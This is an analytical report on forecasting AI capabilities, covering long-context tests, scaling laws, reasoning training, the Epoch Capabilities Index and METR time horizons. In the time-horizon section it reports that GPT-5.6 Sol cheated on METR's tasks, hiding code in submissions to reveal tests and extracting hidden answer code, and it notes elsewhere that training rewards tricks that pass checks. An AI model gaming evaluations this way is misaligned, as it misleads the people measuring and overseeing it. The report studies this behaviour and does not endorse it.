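By the 80% standard, effective length on this test grew from about 128,000 tokens to the whole window in half a year. GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten points higher than GPT-5.5 in the shorter range but no higher in the longer one, where Astra then gained more than 22 points. A forecaster extrapolating from GPT-5.5 and Sol would have predicted a plateau in the longer range.

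All four scores are OpenAI's own and reflect its models' best settings, with very high reasoning effort for the first two and whichever effort level scored highest for the others. Settings matter a lot on this test. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens, 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9%, which differ in reasoning effort and averaging method. Comparisons between companies are harder still. The survey lists a score of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 million tokens, from Anthropic's own tests, while OpenAI's page lists 32.2% for its successor, Opus 4.7. The newer model may really have been worse at this task, but different test conditions could also account for some of the drop.

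There is little independent evidence on the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on its overall index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the long-context test AA-LCR as one of nine tests in that index, so the equal totals neither confirm nor contradict Astra's jump on MRCR.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 also include Graphwalks, in which the input describes a network of links between nodes with meaningless names. In the main version, the model starts at one node and works outwards through the links. GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% at 256,000 tokens and 45.4% at 1 million, up from 62.5% and 9.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 could find the right one of eight similar passages in a very long text about three-quarters of the time, but it did much worse when it had to follow links through a text that long. A longer Graphwalks input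 also contains a larger network, which takes more work, so length alone doesn't explain the lower score at 1 million tokens. Astra's launch announcement gives long-context results only for MRCR.

By late October, Mirendil had used RULER for a basic check of Fern, its model with a 10-million-token window, and planned to publish full long-context results later (杨, 2026, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*). The check is weak evidence of how well Fern combines facts at that length, because several of RULER's tasks only involve finding planted items.

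### Why accuracy falls with length

Chroma measured the decline without explaining it, but the arithmetic of attention suggests one cause. When a model relates a token to earlier ones, it turns their relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e to the power of the token's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores m points higher than n irrelevant ones, which all score the same. Its weight is then

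e^m / (e^m + n)

If the relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of the others, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others and 2% among a million. To keep half the weight, it needs a lead equal to the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens, which is 6.9 points for a thousand and 13.8 for a million. This is a simplified case, because real models run many attention steps in parallel and in sequence, and training can teach them to score relevant tokens more sharply. Astra's results suggest that dilution isn't a hard limit at a million tokens.

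Distracting passages make this worse because their scores are close to the needle's. If eight passages score equally, each gets at most an eighth of the weight, however short the text. Longer documents also tend to contain more distracting passages. For example, a 600-page contract has more clauses about termination than a 6-page one.

Removing distractors before the model reads the text improves accuracy. *UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) added a small selector that uses the model's internal representations to pick out relevant passages. This raised accuracy on NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens from 1.0% to 24.8% without changing the model, so the surrounding text had caused some of the failures. The model still got most questions wrong, either because the selector missed the needle or because the model couldn't connect it to the question. Nvidia researchers argue that models mostly don't need their full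 context windows. Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026) reports that in their tests, regular summaries and keyword search usually did as well as the full context, at a fraction of the cost.

The evidence is mixed on whether the position of information in a long text affects how well models use it. Chroma found no notable difference between its 11 needle positions, although people often assume that models overlook the middle. In the copying task, models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Position may have mattered only in this task because copying, unlike finding a needle, requires an exact location.

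Training data is probably another cause. A million tokens is about seven novels, and few natural documents are that long. Even in most books, the last few pages are enough to predict the next token well, so a model gets little practice during pretraining at connecting a detail in chapter 2 with one in chapter 40. Developers can generate artificial exercises, but exercises in finding information are much easier to make than exercises in reasoning about it. A program can quickly produce many MRCR-style conversations with answers, but someone has to read 40 contracts to write a good question about how they interact. Some of the rapid progress on MRCR may therefore come from practice on similar tasks, which would carry over only partly to real documents.

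### Forecasting the gap

Questions that combine facts are harder partly because errors compound. If a model has a 96% chance of finding each fact, and the errors are independent, it finds all of five facts 82% of the time. At 74% per fact, it finds all five only 22% of the time. A modest improvement in finding single facts can therefore greatly improve a model's ability to combine them, which is consistent with the rise from 9.4% to 45.4% on Graphwalks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

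Multiplying errors are probably only part of the explanation, though. A question about linked facts may refer only to the first of them. The model has to find that fact, use it to work out what to look for next, and then search again for something that isn't in the question. A planted-sentence test doesn't measure this skill, so a perfect score on one is poor evidence that a model can answer questions about linked facts.

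A forecast that models will "handle a million tokens" is therefore too vague to check, because it has already come true for GPT-6 Astra on eight-needle MRCR but was false for GPT-5.5 on Graphwalks. There is little left to forecast on MRCR, since Astra's scores are at or near the maximum in both of the longest ranges. Scores for linked facts at a million tokens can still rise, and they rose so fast in early 2026 that a leading model will probably pass 80% on a test like Graphwalks at that length by the end of 2027. The same forecast for 10 million tokens is much less certain, because few developers train models at that length and the hardest questions about real documents are also the most expensive to write and check.

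## Can reasoning be predicted from training computation?

A company planning a large training run can predict the new model's pretraining loss fairly well from smaller runs, and its average score on a broad set of tests moderately well. It is much harder to predict whether the model will manage a particular kind of reasoning. Even the loss surprised outsiders in 2026, when OpenAI's models began improving several times faster than before.

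### The scaling law

The basic scaling law for pretraining is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because text is partly unpredictable. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". No amount of training could bring the probability of the last word close to 100%, since other words, such as "music" or "dogs", could also end the sentence. The rest of the loss is avoidable. A sets its size at the starting budget, and α (alpha) sets how quickly extra computation reduces it.

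Researchers find the three constants by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses. In 2022 Google's laboratory DeepMind did this to design Chinchilla, a model that took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train. DeepMind's results correspond to roughly E = 1.7, α = 0.15 and A = 0.25, if C is measured in multiples of Chinchilla's training computation.

| Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
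|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.950 | – |
| 10 | 0.177 | 1.877 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 1.825 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 1.789 | 0.037 |

Every tenfold increase in training computation removes 29% of the avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about a hundred times the computation. The absolute reduction gets smaller from row to row. A company that increases its training computation by the same factor each year should therefore see its models' loss fall by a little less each year.

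The formula assumes that the company divides its computation well between a bigger model and more data. DeepMind's fuller version has a separate term for each:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A very large model trained on too little text has a small N term and a large D term, so adding parameters would hardly help.

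### From loss to accuracy

Few customers care about a model's loss, so forecasters also predict benchmark scores. They plot the scores of existing models against their losses and fit an S-curve. To forecast a new model's score, they use the scaling law to predict its loss from its planned computation, then use the S-curve to predict its score from that loss.

Suppose the S-curve for some benchmark passes 50% at a loss of 1.825:

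accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−40 × (1.825 − loss)))

A model with a thousand times Chinchilla's computation should have a loss of 1.789, which gives an accuracy of 81%. If its loss turns out to be 1.799, the accuracy is 74%. An error of about half a percent in the loss lowers the accuracy by seven points because this part of the S-curve is steep.

The first step can go wrong when the fitted constants stop holding at larger budgets, or when the company changes its data or training methods. In the second step, if every existing model still scores at chance, the scores can't be used to estimate the loss at which accuracy starts to climb. The S-curve also shifts over time, because developers keep finding ways to improve the performance of the same pretrained model.

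*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving overall. Someone who fitted an S-curve relating scores to loss in 2025 would therefore have underestimated the scores of 2026, even if they had forecast every loss perfectly.

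The gap can also appear suddenly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but index scores of 127 and 149. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on that index, so a forecast from loss alone would have missed about 16 months of progress, much of it from reinforcement learning.

### A back-test on 36 models

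Epoch AI tried the two-step method on past models in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The data covered 11 model designs at 36 sizes, and the largest training run used about 100,000 times as much computation as the smallest. The two benchmarks were BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Developers rarely publish losses on the same text, so Epoch AI estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. To compare efficient and inefficient training runs on one scale, it then calculated how much computation a model with a good balance of parameters and training tokens would need to reach that loss. Epoch AI tested the S-curve by fitting it only to the weaker models and comparing its predictions with the stronger models' scores.

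When the stronger models had ten times the training computation of the weaker models used to predict them, predictions of the overall score were wrong by 6 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to tell a mediocre model from a strong one, but not to rank two close competitors. The error grew as the gap in computation widened. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than the average over many tasks. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but predictions for some were far off, particularly for those scored by multiple choice.

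The study also forecast that models would reach 80% on BIG-Bench, which it took as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ training operations. It gave about a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶. In December 2023, Google's report on its first Gemini models gave scores of 83.6% for Gemini Ultra and 83.1% for GPT-4 on the benchmark's hard subset. GPT-4 had been on sale since March, three months before the forecast came out. Neither Google nor OpenAI had published how much computation its model was trained with, so outsiders could not check the amount the study predicted. Both benchmarks have since become saturated.

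### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Single tasks are hard to forecast partly because scores on some of them stay near zero as training computation increases, then rise sharply. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If reasoning generally emerges this way, researchers can't forecast it from experiments on small models.

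A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in which they argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. For example, if a problem has ten steps and errors are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem is the accuracy per step to the tenth power. Errors also compound when a question combines several facts from a long text.

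| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a problem with ten steps that must all be correct, raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 70% adds only 3 points to the final score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55. A tester who looks only at final answers would therefore see little progress for years and then a sudden jump, even if the model had improved steadily. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth rise. More than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong.

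Partial credit is of limited use to an engineer, who needs the correct number and can't use a sum with only four of its five digits right. Such users need forecasts of the sudden rise in exact answers. A smooth measure helps them only if someone knows how many steps the task has and how fast accuracy per step is improving. That may be possible for a school exercise, but nobody knows how many steps a research problem in mathematics has until someone has solved it. Errors also aren't independent. A model that checks its work can recover from a slip, while one that has misunderstood the problem may get every later step wrong.

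The back-test suggests that apparent jumps also arose because early studies tested only a handful of model sizes, too few to distinguish a steep curve from a sudden jump. With more models, Epoch AI could trace the curve for many tasks, although some still departed clearly from an S-curve.

In practice, a steep smooth curve and a real jump are about equally hard to forecast, because in both cases performance looks flat at lower levels of training computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, made a related point about OpenAI's loss record, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

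### Right answers that turn wrong

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) describes a further problem with multiple-choice tests. It examines how researchers convert models' probabilities into scores, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. This probability rises fairly predictably with training computation. The researchers then compare it with the probabilities of the other listed options, and mark the question right if the correct option has the highest. Each step weakened the relation between score and computation.

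Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the correct option a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 3%. Its answer is marked correct. A larger model, which has learned more about the format and the subject, gives them 20% and 25%. Its answer is marked wrong, even though its probability for the correct option is five times as high. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, but the scaling law for loss covers only the probability of the text that actually came next.

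One remedy is to forecast a proxy, such as the probability of the correct answer, and convert it to accuracy at the end. The proxy starts to change while accuracy is still at the level of guessing, so results from small models become useful. But the conversion is difficult because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Reasoning models mostly avoid this difficulty because they write out an answer rather than being scored on the probabilities of four options, though their long solutions are exposed to the ten-step problem.

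### Ways round the loss

Other researchers have tried to predict scores without using the loss. For *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used benchmark scores from about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying capabilities accounted for most of the differences between models. Model families varied in how efficiently they turned computation into these capabilities, but models with similar capabilities performed similarly on harder tasks, whatever their family. The method predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from simpler benchmarks and weaker models.

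That test was on a stronger model, GPT-4, but the model already existed, and the prediction used its scores on other benchmarks, which a company doesn't have before training. The work also predates reasoning models, which changed how much ability developers get from a given pretraining run.

Krajewski and colleagues went straight from computation to accuracy in December 2025, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their basic law, for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, is

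−ln(accuracy) = A × C^(−α)

An accuracy of 50% makes the left-hand side 0.693. With an α of 0.15, ten times the computation lowers that to 0.491, an accuracy of 61%, and a hundred times the computation raises accuracy to 71%. The direct law extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors from the first step carry over into the second.

They tested the direct law on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, using two mixtures of training data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest run took about 3.6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI's BIG-Bench forecast was for a model trained with about 1,700 times as many. The results are therefore good evidence that small developers can use the law to plan their next model, but much weaker evidence about the largest models.

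*Prescriptive Scaling* (February 2026) made the most relevant check against later models. It estimated the score a developer can reach from a given pretraining budget with the post-training methods of the day. It fitted curves along the upper edge of the scores, where the best-tuned models lie, rather than through the average. It fitted these curves to older generations of models and tested them on newer releases.

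For most tasks, the best score for a given amount of pretraining computation stayed roughly the same across model generations, so computation set a fairly stable ceiling for many abilities. The exception was mathematical reasoning, which developers were working hardest to improve. Its best score for a given amount of computation kept rising with each generation.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss let outsiders check the first step of the forecast on some of the world's strongest models. Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines, joined at February 2026, to figures that go back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, leaving out one unreleased internal model. The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*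 (2026) that METR puts it between four and ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

At METR's central rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the little over three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart, and that there was then a huge drop to GPT-6.2.

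Perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, is more intuitive than the loss itself. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. This corresponds to a loss of 0.69, which is within the range that OpenAI expects to be transformative. At the new rate, perplexity falls by about 14% a year, compared with 2% at the old rate.

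Part of the speed-up may come from how it was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat, but it can't explain a break two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a different artefact, because recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov found that losses on code and on web text moved closely together in downloadable models, so the extra code is less likely to matter much. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small.

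### Why a fixed law missed it

With steady growth in computation, the scaling law gives a gradual slowdown. For it to give a sevenfold acceleration with the same constants, the logarithm of computation would have to grow seven times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining computation had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, a year. Even a fourfold acceleration, the bottom of METR's range, would need 256-fold growth a year, which is faster than any company can buy chips.

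The calculation is very different if the earlier budget was hardly growing. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. If the budget for the base models had grown by only 30% a year before the break, a sevenfold acceleration would require growth of about sixfold a year, which is quite ordinary. The scaling law would then have held all along, and forecasters would have erred by extrapolating over time, when the law relates loss to computation. OpenAI's chart shows only dates, so Raschka would like to see the same plot against computation.

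Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this if much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. The two companies use different test data, so we can't tell from the curves which has the better predictor.

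The constants also change over time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and training recipes of 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave the same benefit as 12 times the computation, and better recipes gave the same benefit as 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, together they are equivalent to about 44 times the computation. In the Chinchilla example, a 44-fold gain in efficiency would lower the loss from 1.95 to 1.84 with no extra computation. This conversion is only illustrative, because Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, not loss, but a law fitted to one year's data and methods clearly goes out of date.

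Small experiments can also miss improvements that appear only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of compute at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that tested the design only on small models would underestimate the gain in its forecast, while one that measured it at full size might overestimate how much it would help with less compute.

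### A break in loss without a break in ability

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in 2026, though both should have turned sharply upwards then if lower loss led directly to higher scores. METR suggests this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models got better at using long answers while their loss barely changed. In 2026 the loss fell quickly and accounted for more of the progress, so overall capabilities could have kept improving at a steady pace.

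The explanation fits GPT-4o and o3, though a missing break is weak evidence by itself because the units of such an index are hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that a two-step forecast from OpenAI's losses, with a fixed S-curve, would have predicted too little progress up to 2025 and too much in 2026. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

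Losses over the next year should help distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI's loss has fallen by an average of about 0.047 a year in the four years since GPT-3.5, which is twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. If the fast fall in 2026 was mostly catch-up, the rate should drop back towards that average once the backlog of ideas runs out. Pachocki instead expects that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027, which would keep the loss falling fast. Catch-up seems to explain past losses better, because it requires no new cause and fits Anthropic's smoother curve. But it can't be used to predict when a slowdown would start, and OpenAI's unreleased model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

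## What did reasoning training do to the trend?

OpenAI's models got much better at mathematics and programming between 2023 and 2025, while their pretraining loss barely changed. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was still in line with the faster pace.

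### How a model learns to reason

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A pretrained model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math question with a known answer. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with intermediate steps and a final answer. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

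The training algorithm scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's connections so that the tokens in the right attempts become a little more likely and those in the wrong attempts a little less likely. It then repeats this with other problems for thousands of rounds.

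If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and must keep finding harder ones as it improves.

A model can learn to reason without being shown examples of good reasoning. Attempts in which it happens to check a step or abandon a bad approach reach the right answer more often, so training makes those habits more common. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to imitate, but its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That rise includes a jump late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

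But the program checks only the result, so training also rewards lucky guesses, which matters for hallucination, and tricks that pass the check without solving the problem.

### More computation for each answer

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted the AIME accuracy of its first reasoning model, o1, against training compute and test-time compute. Both curves are roughly straight lines when compute is on a logarithmic scale. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from these charts that a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times as much test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. But training is a one-time expense, while test-time compute adds to the expense of every answer. The leading models now get nearly every AIME question right.

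Longer answers help partly because the model can catch its own mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90% of the time, which gives it a 35% chance of a right answer. If it found and fixed half of its errors, its accuracy per step would rise to 95% and its chance of a right answer to 60%.

Another way to use more computation is to make many attempts and choose among them. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% with a single attempt, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scorer chose from 1,000. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even when most attempts are wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts will almost always be right. If one tempting wrong answer instead comes up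 40% of the time, voting makes the result worse.

A rising trend in benchmark scores can therefore come from better models, from more computation per answer, or from both.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a common scale even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark. Starting with only the scores, Epoch AI fits the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes that make the S-curve formula reproduce those scores as closely as possible.

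Suppose all slopes are 1. On an easy test, an old model scores 27% and a newer one scores 50%, which puts the newer model 1 unit ahead. On a harder test, the newer model scores 27% and the latest one scores 50%. The latest model is then 2 units ahead of the old one, although no test included both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

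Epoch AI fitted one line to 10 record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The last column below extends the first line beyond February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out.

| Release | Model | Index score | Line for reasoning models | Older line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 137 | 133 |
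| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | 138 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 155 | 141 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 160 | 143 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 162 | 144 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 166 | 145 |

Epoch AI fit the line to the models in the first five rows, so their scores should be close to it. Astra is a real test of the line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score that matches the line's prediction. The 90% prediction interval for that month was roughly 162 to 171. A month earlier, the trend had seemed to be weakening. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 between June and mid-August, and by then the record was 2 points below the line.

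Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead. Lee had given Fable 5.1 a score of 164, so scores can shift by a couple of points when Epoch AI updates the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

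### Time horizons

METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model tries each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon should complete a one-hour task 80% of the time and a 16-hour task 20% of the time.

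A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

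METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| New tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
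| New tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| New tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, or 4.6-fold growth a year. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The 95% interval for the new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so growth could be about 5-fold to 11-fold a year.

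METR's measurements can no longer show which growth rate is right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new tasks in November 2025. Annual growth of 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold or 17-fold would raise that to 19, 37 or about 90 hours by November 2026. All three forecasts are above 16 hours, and METR warned when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 that measurements above that length were unreliable.

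Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

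In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with new tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some of these tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### A one-time gain or a lasting change?

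Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight shapes for the trend, including a single straight line, accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. It fitted each shape to the early data, measured how well it predicted scores over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. Separate lines gave the best predictions for the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether the pace changed once or has been rising all along.

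One explanation for the faster pace is that reinforcement learning started with very little computation. Suppose it takes 1% of a company's training computation and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would use the whole budget in about ten months, and after that it could grow only fourfold a year. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, as it did for o1, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would then fall by four-fifths. On this account, the gains already made would last, but progress should return to about 6 points a year.

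Evidence from 2025 suggests that scaling up reinforcement learning lengthened horizons steadily rather than suddenly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, and no 2025 model had made a very large jump.

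The faster pace could also last, either because developers keep finding new problems with checkable answers or because AI now does much of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's research work probably caused most of the increase. If so, progress should get faster still as models improve.

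Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The public scores fit that reading, since GPT-6 Astra's score fell on the straight line Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June.

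Astra's score counts against an early fade. If progress had returned to the old pace at the start of 2026, the record in September would have been about 160, not 166. A later fade is still possible. If the old pace had returned in September, the record would probably stay inside Epoch AI's prediction interval until about April 2027, so the models released since September can't rule it out.

The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 could also have hidden shrinking gains from reinforcement learning. The scores up to September therefore suggest a lasting increase in the overall pace, but they are poor evidence that reasoning training alone can sustain it.

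### Weak points in the measurements

The human completion times for METR's longest tasks are the least reliable. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only 5 and estimated the rest. The strongest models solve almost all the shorter tasks, so their time horizons depend on these few long ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also called the benchmark nearly saturated.

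ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is a good reply on the question of growth, because counting the people who had failed at a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, the experts' times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

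The scales also depend on modelling choices. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty rises with the time humans need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, so models crossed this easier range early in the period of apparent acceleration.

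That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon doubled about every 113 days over that period, and all of this growth was beyond the easy stretch, though both horizon estimates have wide intervals.

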